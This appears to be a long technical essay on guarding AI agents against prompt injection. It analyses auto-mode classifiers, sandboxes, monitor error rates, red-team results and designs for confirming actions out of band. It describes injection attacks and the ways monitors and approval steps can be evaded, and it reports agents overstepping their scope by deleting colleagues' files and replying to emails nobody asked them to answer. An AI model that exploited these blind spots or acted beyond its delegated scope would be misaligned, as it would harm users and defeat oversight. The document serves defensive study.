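Suppose a programmer tells Claude Code to cancel a stalled job on a cluster, a group of computers shared by many people. The agent queries the cluster and proposes to cancel job abc123, a name the programmer never mentioned. The classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in the query result or made it up, because it doesn't receive the result. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injections.

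In an incident adapted from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the one with the closest matching name, which may have belonged to someone else. Auto mode blocks such actions under a rule that anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user approves it. The rule prevents some serious mistakes, but it can also block an agent that has correctly identified the job.

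Legitimate instructions in tool results cause a similar problem. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injections, gives the example of a website that asks the visitor to confirm an action by entering a code sent to their inbox. An agent that ignored all instructions from websites couldn't finish the task. A monitor that never received the page would see an agent that was supposed to be changing a delivery address open the user's email, copy a security code and type it into a website, exactly as a thief's agent would.

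### Supplying facts without the text

A monitor can get some of the missing evidence from ordinary code. Before running a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code checks whether any exist and passes the result to the classifier. It also checks whether a code upload is going to a public, private or trusted destination. These checks give the classifier facts without exposing it to anything a stranger has written. After red-teaming by the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context of this kind, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

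Claude Code lets operators add their own facts by attaching a program that runs after a tool call and writes a note for the classifier. On the shared cluster, such a program could look up who owns job abc123 and report that it belongs to the current user. The program has to take the owner's name from the cluster's records. If it copied the job's description, anyone able to edit that description could write to the classifier.

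Sometimes the agent can supply the missing detail. For example, the command `rm -rf "$VAR"` deletes the folder whose path is stored in a variable, along with everything in it. The classifier blocks the command if the transcript doesn't show what the variable contains. The agent can then repeat the command with the path written out, so the classifier can judge whether deleting that folder fits the request. The classifier still has no information about how the agent chose the folder.

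Trusted context needs protection too. Anthropic lets operators list the repositories, web domains and storage that the classifier should trust, but it ignores any such list stored in a project's own settings files. Otherwise, a downloaded project could list an attacker's server as trusted. The classifier also treats any upload destination added after the session began as untrusted, which prevents a misled agent from adding a destination and then sending code there.

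As an exception, the classifier reads CLAUDE.md, a project's written instructions for the agent, so that a rule such as "never force push" applies to both the agent and the classifier. This is useful when the user's own team wrote the file. But a stranger's project can also include a CLAUDE.md, and its text would reach both, which isolation is supposed to prevent.

Code can also track where an argument came from, as SIEVE does, without showing the monitor the surrounding text. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) recommends asking for human approval when untrusted data has influenced a call, rather than basing that decision only on how dangerous the tool is. The paper's monitor uses fixed rules, so injected text can't make it allow a forbidden action. In tests with two small open models, 2 of 156 attacks got through on one and 12 of 156 on the other. All 14 involved the same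 task, in which the attacker falsified the content of an action that the rules permitted. The rules determined which attack could succeed, and its success rate depended on how often the model followed the injected instructions.

The paper lists legitimate arguments that come from untrusted data as one of the remaining problems. In the refund case, code could trace the new account number to the ticket, but a genuine request would also trace back to the ticket, so someone would still have to contact the customer to check.

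## How often do monitors fail, and what changes when attackers adapt?

A shop can phone a customer about one suspicious refund, but it may not be able to do so for every tool call a monitor flags if many of the flags are mistakes.

### Ten attacks in a million calls

Suppose an agent makes one million tool calls, and ten of them come from injected instructions. Its monitor has the error rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a classifier approves actions in the user's place. The monitor blocks 0.4% of harmless calls and misses 5.7% of harmful ones.

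| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls | 4,000 | 995,990 | 999,990 |
| Injected calls | 9.4 | 0.6 | 10 |

Only about one blocked call in 425 is an attack. Catching more attacks would hardly improve that ratio, because a monitor that caught all ten would still block 4,000 harmless calls. For half the blocked calls to be attacks, the monitor could block no more than about one in 106,000 harmless calls.

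The rate of ten attacks in a million is an assumption. If there were 1,000 instead, about one alarm in five would be for a real attack. Anthropic measured the 0.4% on its own employees' coding sessions and the 5.7% on synthetic exfiltration attempts, so the rates could be quite different for other kinds of work.

The harm from 4,000 false alarms depends on what happens after a block. If every block ended the task, the operator could lose 4,000 tasks to stop nine attacks. In auto mode, where the agent can try another way, a false alarm usually adds one step.

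A misled agent can also try again after a block. Auto mode prompts the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and if no user is present, it ends the run. If the classifier had an independent 5.7% chance of missing each of three harmful calls, at least one would get through 16% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because a classifier tends to classify similar calls the same way, or higher, because the agent may try something quite different.

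The operator could also ask a person to confirm every flagged call. That would mean about 4,000 requests instead of a million, but someone who approved them all without reading would be right 99.8% of the time.

The number of blocks also doesn't show how useful a monitor is. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a block, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But with a false positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would cause a block in about 10% of sessions if each session had 26 harmless calls.

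### When no attack succeeds

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and Codex with 72 injection scenarios, trying each one ten times. Anthropic commissioned the test but had no access to the scenarios. The attacks were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison, so they were new to every model tested. An attack succeeded if it caused irreversible harm, such as stolen data or a fraudulent payment.

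| Attack success rate | Permission checks off | Permission checks on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude result is little evidence of how well auto mode works, because the models alone resisted almost every attack. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. A monitor that missed half of all attacks would still have a one in four chance of stopping both.

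Codex had a much higher baseline, with 137 of 720 attacks succeeding when its checks were off. With Auto-review, in which a second agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox, 42 succeeded, a drop of 69%. Some of that drop may be due to the sandbox, because turning off the checks also removes it. Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser connection, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, so Anthropic advises reading the results as a measure of the underlying models.

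The number of attempts also makes the zero look more precise than it is. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But ten attempts at one scenario are closer to one test repeated than to ten separate tests. Counting each of the 72 scenarios once raises the limit to about 4%.

Older figures show that repeated attempts can be far from independent. In Anthropic's February 2026 results for Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6%. Independent attempts would have reached that level by the eighth. Attacks in large collections can also lack independence. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that thousands of recorded attacks may be variations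 on one.

Old attacks also rarely work on newer agents, so monitors have little to catch. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 244 AgentDojo cases each. Across the 732 runs, no injection led an agent to propose an out-of-scope action, so the runs could measure only false alarms. Claude Code's checker blocked about 12% of authorised actions, Qwen Code's about 13% and Codex's 0.7%. At 12%, a million harmless calls would produce 120,000 false alarms, 30 times as many as in the earlier example.

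The number of injections left for a monitor to catch depends on the model it protects. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October 2026 finding that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. If OpenAI used the same tests for both, a monitor protecting Sol would have about 14 times as many successful injections to catch.

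Even the best models still fail in harder tests. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 benchmark, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider during long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor is a security company, so it has a commercial reason to look for attacks that work, but its results help balance those from tests that the models' developers commission.

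### Miss rates depend on the attacks

Even when attackers don't adapt, a monitor's miss rate can vary widely between types of document. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* tested small injection detectors on attacks in emails and in tables. Sentinel caught 82% of the email attacks but only 2% of the table attacks, while PIGuard caught 96% of the email attacks and 94% of the table attacks.

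PIGuard's precision on the emails was 0.79, so about four in five of its alarms were true. But half of the texts in the test set were attacks. These figures imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts. At that rate, it would raise about 250,000 false alarms for the agent with ten attacks in a million calls.

Red-teaming gives a closer estimate of what a determined attacker would find. Over two weeks, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and tested whether auto mode would block them. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the successful attacks and held back others. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo then tested it on the attacks it had held back.

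On the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version missed 120 out of 1,000 such attacks, the new version would catch 60 of those and miss about 18 others, for a total of 78 misses. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

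The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. But its announcement doesn't include a false positive rate for the new version, so part of the gain may come from blocking more calls of every kind. A fixed set of attacks also doesn't test how well the strengthened classifier holds up against an attacker who studies it and adapts.

Attacks written for a particular monitor succeed more often than fixed test attacks. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that one written for auto mode with Opus 5 worked in three or four of every five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but enough to show that a zero on the Trajectory Labs test doesn't mean auto mode stops every attack.

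Red-teamers also caused OpenAI's Auto-review to make wrong judgments, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system to provide deterministic guarantees. A model that judges each email can make it unlikely that an agent will email an outside address, but it can't guarantee that this never happens, as a fixed rule can.

An operator may not notice that attackers have adapted. If adaptation raises the miss rate from 5.7% to 60%, the monitor catches four of the ten attacks instead of nine, and total blocked calls fall only from about 4,009 to 4,004.

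### Does the text show what the user delegated?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that some attacks will remain however good monitors become. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that a transfer of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. They apply the theory to an agent's actions, judging whether an action is legitimate by who asked for it, who receives the result, whose interests are involved, what the action is, and what authority lies behind it.

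For an agent, that authority comes from what the user delegated. An email may ask for a travel refund and state that the department head has approved it. The agent may be right to act on the email if the approval is real, but the email is an attack if the claim is false. A defence that ignores every such statement would also ignore real approvals.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause. In one email, the clause claims that the recipient's AI assistant already has authority to reply. In the other, it says only that an automated reply would be fine. They then tested whether two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection classifier, could tell the emails apart.

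They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a randomly chosen email with the false claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing gives 0.5. The older version of Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and the newer one 0.59.

These scores are not enough to prove the argument. Meta trained Prompt Guard to find attempts to override a model's instructions, and these emails were deliberately written without any. The clauses also differ in wording, so a classifier trained on similar emails might learn to separate them. But no classifier that reads only the email could tell whether a reply is legitimate, because that depends on whether the user asked for a summary or told the agent to answer the mail.

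*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests this limit more directly, using business tasks that each have an authorised and an unauthorised version. In 140 of its 142 tasks, the initial text is identical in both versions, so a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same text can get both versions right in at most two tasks (1.4%). Random guessing would, on average, get both right in a quarter of tasks.

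Even agents that receive the user's request can ignore its limits. When the user asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 70B should not have replied to any emails, but it replied to 49.8% of the neutral ones and 54.0% of those that falsely claimed authority. The false claim raised the reply rate by only about four percentage points.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better at first, with fixed emails succeeding in 0.67% of cases. When an automated attacker could revise the emails after each failure, it succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The attacker had up to 45 attempts per scenario, but its first email worked in 61.4% of cases, so repetition explains only part of the increase. The assistant had no monitor, and its instructions were to act without asking the user first. The experiment therefore tested the model's own judgement, and a gate that held each email for approval would have changed the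 outcome.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also give a short proof. Consider two situations, one in which an action is appropriate and one in which an attacker has made it look appropriate. Suppose the agent has exactly the same evidence in both, and acts on it with probability p. Then

P(acts in the attack) + P(refuses the legitimate action) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of these errors must have a probability of one half or more. For example, the thief's refund request is identical to one that a customer who has changed banks might send, so an agent that approves 20% of such requests pays 20% of the thieves and refuses 80% of the customers.

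The proof supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. It doesn't show how often an agent will meet two situations it can't distinguish, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that verification can separate them. If the agent can check an approval against company records or ask the user, it has different evidence in each situation.

### What a written scope can fix

Many errors that look like failures of judgement come from unwritten rules. Yang and colleagues showed this with 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one, a user asked an agent to delete outdated experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the permission checker approved. When Yang and colleagues specified that the agent could delete only the user's own files, the checker blocked the same action.

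With the original requests, the checkers approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorised ones, so its verdicts were only loosely related to what the user had authorised. The tasks come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested auto mode. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that this earlier test found a miss rate of up to 81% and that the classifier did not cover 36.8% of actions.

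Using a stronger model as the checker didn't solve the problem. Misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 out of 35 for Qwen Code. For Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On authorised actions from the AgentDojo runs, false blocks rose from 23 to 134 out of 224.

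For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the request nor the tool results contained the rule that forbade the action. Yang and colleagues stated the permitted scope in each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again. The miss rates below cover all 143 actions.

| Checker | Misses before | Misses after | False blocks before | False blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
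| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the scope reduced both kinds of error at once because it gave the checkers evidence they had lacked. It also helped the agents. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

Tool results helped checkers more once the scope was clear. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in an earlier query result. In a separate comparison across nine models, checkers given the written scope missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. Hiding tool results to protect a checker from injected text can therefore make it miss many more of these cancellations.

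This is the best answer to the delegation argument, though it has limits. Yang and colleagues took their scope statements from the benchmark's answer key, so the rules were complete and correct, which an ordinary user's rules may not be. Also, no attacker caused the out-of-scope actions. A checker can also recognise a limit without enforcing it. In one run, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, mostly because it classed their effects as small or reversible.

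In the refund case, the shop could allow refunds only to the card used for the order. The monitor could then block the thief without inferring who wrote the ticket. It would also block a real customer who had changed banks, so the shop would need another way to serve them, such as a phone call.

### How two monitors combine

An operator may hope that one monitor will catch what another misses. The chance that an attack gets past both is

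P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed).

Suppose monitor A misses 20% of attacks and monitor B misses 5.7%. If their errors are independent, 1.1% of attacks get past both. If every attack that gets past B also gets past A, 5.7% get past both. Monitor A then adds no protection, but it can still add false alarms. If A blocks 1% of harmless calls and B blocks 0.4%, together they block between 1% and 1.4%.

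Two monitors often miss the same attacks because some attacks are hard for both. In a hypothetical test, 900 attacks are off-topic and 100 are on-topic, meaning they resemble the agent's normal work. Each monitor misses 2% of the off-topic attacks and 60% of the on-topic ones, and their errors are independent within each group.

| | Off-topic attacks | On-topic attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
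| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missed by each monitor | 18 | 60 | 78 |
| Missed by both | 0.4 | 36 | 36 |

Each monitor misses 7.8% of attacks overall. Of every 1,000 attacks, 36 get past both monitors, whereas multiplying the two miss rates would predict about 6. If attackers adapt by sending only on-topic attacks, 360 in 1,000 get past both, although neither monitor has changed.

Hiding tool results from auto mode's classifier reduces one source of shared error, but two monitors can also fail together because both lack the same fact. If neither has a record of who owns the thief's bank account, their errors are no longer independent for on-topic attacks, and the combined miss rate could approach 60%. A third monitor without that fact would barely reduce that rate. A simple rule that compares the new account with the order record could stop the refund, though it would miss most other attacks.

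## Which tool calls should wait for confirmation?

The shop could hold any refund to a new account until an employee has phoned the customer. Holding every tool call would be impractical, because an employee who must approve each ticket the agent opens might as well open it themselves. The gate therefore needs criteria for which tool calls to hold.

### When asking is worth the trouble

Let p be the probability that a proposed call is harmful, and L the loss that would remain after the shop had done everything it could to put things right. Let q be the chance that the person asked would spot a harmful call and refuse it, and c the cost of asking, which is mostly that person's time. Asking pays when

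q × p × L > c.

As a made-up example, suppose a question costs the shop $0.25, employees catch half of the harmful refunds they are asked about, and 1 in 1,000 proposed refunds is fraudulent. Asking about a $20 refund saves one cent on average, which is less than the question costs, so the refund should run without confirmation. Asking about a $2,000 refund saves $1 on average, and asking is worthwhile for any refund above $500. But if 1 in 20 requests to pay a different account comes from a thief, asking about even a $20 refund to a different account saves $0.50 on average, so that refund should wait for confirmation.

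An operator will rarely know p or q, but the formula shows which facts about a call matter. L depends on how much damage the action can do and whether anyone can undo it. It also depends on whether the action reaches people or systems outside the user's control, since undoing it then requires their cooperation. The probability p rises after the agent has read untrusted content, because that content may contain injected instructions.

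The gate has to count damage over a series of calls as well as for each one. A hundred $20 refunds would each stay under a $500 limit but together cost the shop $2,000, so the gate also needs a limit on the daily total.

### Deletion and disclosure

If an agent deletes a file, a backup can restore it, provided the agent couldn't delete the backup too, but nothing similar can undo the leak of a secret. *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, gives the example of an agent that reviews a stranger's code and finds a comment telling it to upload the programmer's private key. The programmer has a checkpoint, a saved copy of the project, which would undo any damage to the files but couldn't make the key secret again.

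The programmer can replace the key, which stops anyone from using the old one, but a shop whose customer list has leaked can't give its customers new names and home addresses. Exporting the list leaves the shop's copy unchanged, so a gate that stopped only calls that change or delete data would let the export through.

The slides recommend deciding in advance which actions must never become routine. An agent can read and edit files within the project without confirmation, but it should always wait for confirmation before publishing code, commenting in public or installing packages. For network uploads, the slides' preferred defence is to restrict network access to approved hosts, which doesn't depend on anyone reading a prompt.

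### What the agent has already read

Software can sort tools by some of these criteria automatically. Model Context Protocol (2026), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools, defines four labels that developers can attach to their tools. The labels indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an open-ended set of outside parties. A tool with no labels counts as the worst case on all four.

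A tool labelled as reaching outside parties may return text that a stranger wrote, so the label matters after a call as well as before it. An application could then mark the session as tainted and require approval for more of the later calls. Model Context Protocol presents this as something a future label could support.

For the support agent, a taint rule alone would be too broad, because nearly every job starts with a ticket, which would taint the session from the first step. A narrower rule checks for what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Injected instructions can make an agent with all three steal data. An agent that can search the customer database and read tickets, but can only save drafts, has no way to send the data out. Adding an email tool to the session makes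 the same search tool more dangerous, and a label on the search tool could not show this.

The labels are also only hints. A malicious developer can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so an application should rely on the labels to skip confirmation only if it trusts the tool's supplier.

### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

Chrome's agent uses both. Parker lists three occasions on which it asks the user for confirmation:

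- Before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records. This trigger is deterministic, because code checks the address against a list and no model is involved.
- Before Chrome signs in to a site with the user's saved password. Parker doesn't call this trigger deterministic, but the model has no direct access to stored passwords, so it can't type one in by itself.
- Before a purchase, a payment, a message or another consequential action. Here the agent "will try to pause" and either get permission or hand the last step to the user. That wording promises an effort, and the Chrome team compares this check to its other safety classifiers, which it is still working to make more accurate.

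The weakest of these triggers covers some of the most harmful actions because someone or something has to interpret the page to recognise them. Code can compare an address with a list, but a button that completes a purchase may be labelled "Buy now" or "Continue", or have no label.

The support agent is easier to guard because it issues refunds through a named tool, so code can recognise every refund, read the amount and the account, and apply the same rule however persuasive the ticket was. Coding agents are harder to guard because a single tool that runs shell commands can do almost anything. Claude Code has a fixed check for commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, including those inside nested commands and short scripts. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the check can miss some of these commands and doesn't replace limits set by the operating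 system. When the check recognises one in auto mode, Claude Code asks the user in the terminal and refuses the deletion if nobody responds within two minutes.

A model can follow instructions that nobody has turned into code. If a user types "wait until I review before deploying", auto mode's classifier treats that as a reason to block a deployment. However, the classifier rereads the conversation each time to find the instruction, so the instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long session. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a deny rule.

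Rules should require confirmation for every dangerous call that code can recognise, and a model should be able to add confirmation prompts but never remove one that a rule requires. In Claude Code, for example, commands that match a user's explicit "ask" rule produce a prompt even in auto mode.

### Auto mode's tiers

Anthropic describes three tiers of decision in auto mode. The first covers tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, and anything the user's own settings allow. Auto mode suspends settings that are too broad, such as permission to run any Python script, because a script can do anything and the classifier would never receive the command.

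The second tier covers edits to files inside the project. These run without a classifier call because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. Current versions make an exception for files that hold the repository's state or the agent's own configuration.

Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to the third tier, the classifier. Its default rules cover irreversible destruction, data sent outside, and changes to systems that other people share, much as the formula would suggest. They also cover actions that weaken security, such as disabling logs. Disabling a log destroys nothing by itself, but it makes later damage harder to notice and repair. A gate that scored each call separately could easily miss this effect.

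A user can lift many of the classifier's blocks by approving the action in the conversation, but the approval has to name the specific danger. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't lift the block, because the user hasn't named the branch the agent would overwrite. Each approval covers only one action unless the user makes it a standing permission.

Anthropic put data exfiltration in a category of hard denials, which the classifier should never approve. A user who wants the transfer must leave auto mode or run the command personally, and organisations can add their own hard denials. The classifier's most common error on overeager actions was to recognise the danger but wrongly conclude that the user had consented. Hard denials are a good way to address this because consent doesn't affect the decision. The classifier still has to recognise that a command would leak data, so a hard denial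 is less certain than a rule that blocks the network connection.

Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code asks the user instead. Operators can't change these limits. Repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks some fact about the user's systems, but they can also mean that an agent keeps attempting something harmful, and the user is better placed to tell which. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

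Claude Code originally ended the run at this point if there was no user to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This prevents a mistaken block from ending a long job, but it also gives a misled agent more attempts. If the classifier's misses were independent, the chance that at least one harmful call gets through would rise from 16% with three attempts to 69% with 20. Operators who run agents overnight may prefer the old behaviour.

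### How a sandbox reduces the number of questions

Codex instead starts by limiting what a command can do if it runs. In the default sandbox, the agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. A command that can't reach the network can't send anyone a secret, so there is much less reason to require confirmation.

The illustrative snapshot that Trębacz and colleagues give of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI shows how much this saves.

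| Arrangement | Questions for the user |
|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 10,000 |
| Ask only when an action would leave the sandbox | 720 |
| Send those 720 to Auto-review first | 3 |

The sandbox removed 92.8% of the possible questions before any model judged an action. Auto-review then denied only 7 of the remaining 720 actions, and Codex had to ask the user about 3 of those. The drop from 720 questions to 3 is 240-fold, close to the roughly 200-fold drop OpenAI reports for Codex sessions in general.

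The sandbox also gives the reviewer fewer chances to make a mistake. If Auto-review had judged all 10,000 actions and denied the same share, it would have denied 97 instead of 7. The actual number would probably be lower, because actions inside the sandbox are less risky.

The figure of three questions in 10,000 actions measures convenience. The snapshot doesn't show whether Auto-review was right to approve the other 713 actions. It also doesn't include harm done inside the sandbox, where an agent could still delete work the user hadn't saved elsewhere. OpenAI notes that the ratios depend on the work and on how the operator sets up the sandbox.

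Sandboxes suit programming because most of the work takes place in local files. A support agent's work mostly affects other people, but a shop can get part of the same benefit by delaying the effects of the agent's actions. The agent can save replies as drafts instead of sending them. If refunds wait in a queue for an hour, they can be cancelled during that hour, so the gate can let the agent create them and require an employee's confirmation only for unusual ones.

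### What the published guidance requires

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the July 2026 specification, states that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls. Applications "SHOULD" also ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. Under the convention the specification follows, developers may depart from a SHOULD for a good reason but not from a MUST, so an agent that never asks for confirmation can still comply. The specification uses MUST for other safeguards. Applications "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted" unless they come from a trusted server, and servers MUST have access controls and limit the rate of calls.

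A draft overview on the Model Context Protocol site sounds stricter: "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." The lower-case "must" doesn't make this a formal requirement, because the page gives such words their formal meaning only in capitals. The protocol also can't enforce the principle, since it governs messages between programs and doesn't control what an application shows its user.

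OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, tells them in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* to "require a human to approve high-impact actions before they are taken". It doesn't define "high-impact", but its examples include deleting a user's documents, posting on social media and sending email. It recommends putting the approval step in the code that performs the action or in the system that receives the request. It also recommends that the receiving system check permissions itself, rather than rely on a language model to decide what is allowed.

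OWASP's 2026 guidance now ranks excessive agency third, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. The security firm Citadelo finds that OWASP's remedies have changed little and still include human approval.

Besides approval, OWASP suggests giving an assistant that summarises email a tool that can't send messages and a login that permits only reading. If the job never needs a tool, removing it is better than asking for confirmation, because the agent then can't make the call even if someone would approve it.

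### The support agent's tools

The support agent doesn't need the export tool to handle tickets, so the shop should remove it. Refunds are part of the job, and the gate can check them against the order record. A dishonest customer could still plant an instruction to refund their own card, so even refunds to the original card need a limit. The shop can make account deletion reversible by suspending the account first. The decisions below apply to calls that serve the employee's request, and they depend on a gate outside the model to enforce them.

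| Tool | Can the shop undo it? | Possible damage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | Nothing to undo | Brings a stranger's text into the agent's context | Run, and treat later calls as exposed to untrusted content |
| Draft reply | Yes, by editing or deleting the draft | None until someone sends it | Run, and leave sending to the employee |
| Issue refund | Often not, once the money has reached another bank | The amount paid, multiplied by the number of refunds | Run if it goes to the original card and stays within limits per refund and per day; otherwise hold until an employee has checked with the customer |
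| Export customers | No | Every customer's personal data | Remove the tool; a manager who needs the list can export it without the agent |
| Delete account | Yes, while the shop keeps a copy that the agent can't erase | One customer loses access and order history | Hold for approval, then suspend the account for 30 days before deleting it |

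## What makes a confirmation independent of the model?

The shop's gate holds a refund to a new account until an employee checks with the customer. This protects the shop only if an agent following an injected instruction can't fake the employee's approval or use it for a different refund.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets out two conditions: taking over the agent must not be enough to produce an approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that runs. Out-of-band confirmation can meet both because the approval travels through a channel that the model can neither read nor write to, and a gate enforces the approval. Most approval steps in use fail at least one condition.

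### Four designs, from weakest to strongest

In the weakest design, the model asks for confirmation itself. For example, it writes in the chat that it is ready to refund the customer and goes ahead if the next message says yes. A hijacked model can omit that the refund is going to a new account, treat an unclear reply as consent, or pay without asking. The model also has no reliable way to tell who replied. Kodathala and colleagues cite *Agents of Chaos*, a red-team study in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner.

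An application can instead pause the agent and show its own dialog. The model can't skip a pause that ordinary code imposes, but it may still write the text in the dialog. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 language models as approvers on one case in which a user wants a report emailed to their boss, and the hijacked agent adds a blind copy to an outside address. The agent's description of the email omits the copy but is otherwise accurate. All 15 models approved the email when they read that description and refused it when they read a card that code had written from the tool call.

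Across 23 attacks, the models refused 30% when they read the agent's descriptions and 98% when they read the cards. With the cards, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, compared with none with the descriptions. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of these mistaken refusals. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

A dialog can also fail after the user has answered. Kodathala and colleagues audited software kits for building agents. In four of the eight approval mechanisms where they could test the link between approval and action, a call's arguments could change after approval. An agent that holds the shop's payment credentials can also bypass the dialog and contact the payment service directly.

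A gate that holds both the pending call and the credentials closes that route. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an earlier system by Kodathala, runs authorisation on a separate machine and uses a credential broker to keep secrets off the agent's machine. A hijacked model can still choose which refunds to propose and write their text. It could also approve its own refund if the agent controls the employee's approval screen, as an agent working inside the employee's browser might.

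Sending the request to the employee's phone removes that possibility, provided the agent can't operate the phone.

| Design | What a hijacked model can still do |
|---|---|
| The model asks in the chat | Misdescribe the action, misread the answer or skip the question |
| The application shows a dialog | Misdescribe the action if it writes the text, and act without the dialog if it has credentials |
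| A gate holds the call and the credentials | Choose which calls to propose, and press the approval button if it controls the screen |
| The gate also requires approval on a separate device | Choose which calls to propose and the text inside them |

In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a card written by trusted code did as well on the agent's own machine as on a phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and an unrelated feature caused the other three differences. But none of the attacks took over the machine's display, so the tests couldn't have shown the phone's main benefit. A phone adds little if the support agent runs on a server and employees approve refunds in a staff system it can't reach, but it adds much more if the agent can move the mouse on the employee's computer.

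### One refund, step by step

Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up (ASU), a gateway that follows the strongest design. Suppose the support agent uses a similar gate and proposes refunding $180 for order 7731 to account 2044179052, which the shop has never paid before.

1. The agent sends the gate the order number, the amount and the account.
2. The gate puts the call into a standard form and stores it, along with the employee's identity and an expiry time. It rejects any field that the refund tool doesn't define, so a second account can't slip in under an unfamiliar name.
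3. Code in the gate writes the description from the stored call: "Refund $180.00 for order 7731 to account 2044179052. New account: not the card used for this order." The model contributes none of this text.
4. The gate computes a hash of the request and sends it to the employee's phone with the description.
5. The employee reads the description and approves it. The phone signs the hash with a private key that the agent can't reach.
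6. The executor, the part of the gate that makes the payment, recomputes the hash from the call it is about to run. It checks the signature, the expiry time and whether anyone has already used the approval. If everything is in order, it marks the approval as used and pays.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a longer text. Changing one digit of the text gives a different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In simplified form, the gate computes

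d = H(tool, arguments, user, expiry time)

c = H(d, request number, single-use number),

where H is the hash function SHA-256 and c is the value the phone signs. The single-use number is a random number that the gate creates for this request.

The standard form matters because a hash depends on how software writes a value. "180" and "180.00" are the same amount but have different hashes. Kodathala and colleagues found a small problem of this kind in an otherwise well-designed Microsoft toolkit. Three of five sample decimals would have produced different hashes in a checker written in another programming language. The checker would then wrongly refuse the action, which is annoying but safer than running an unapproved one.

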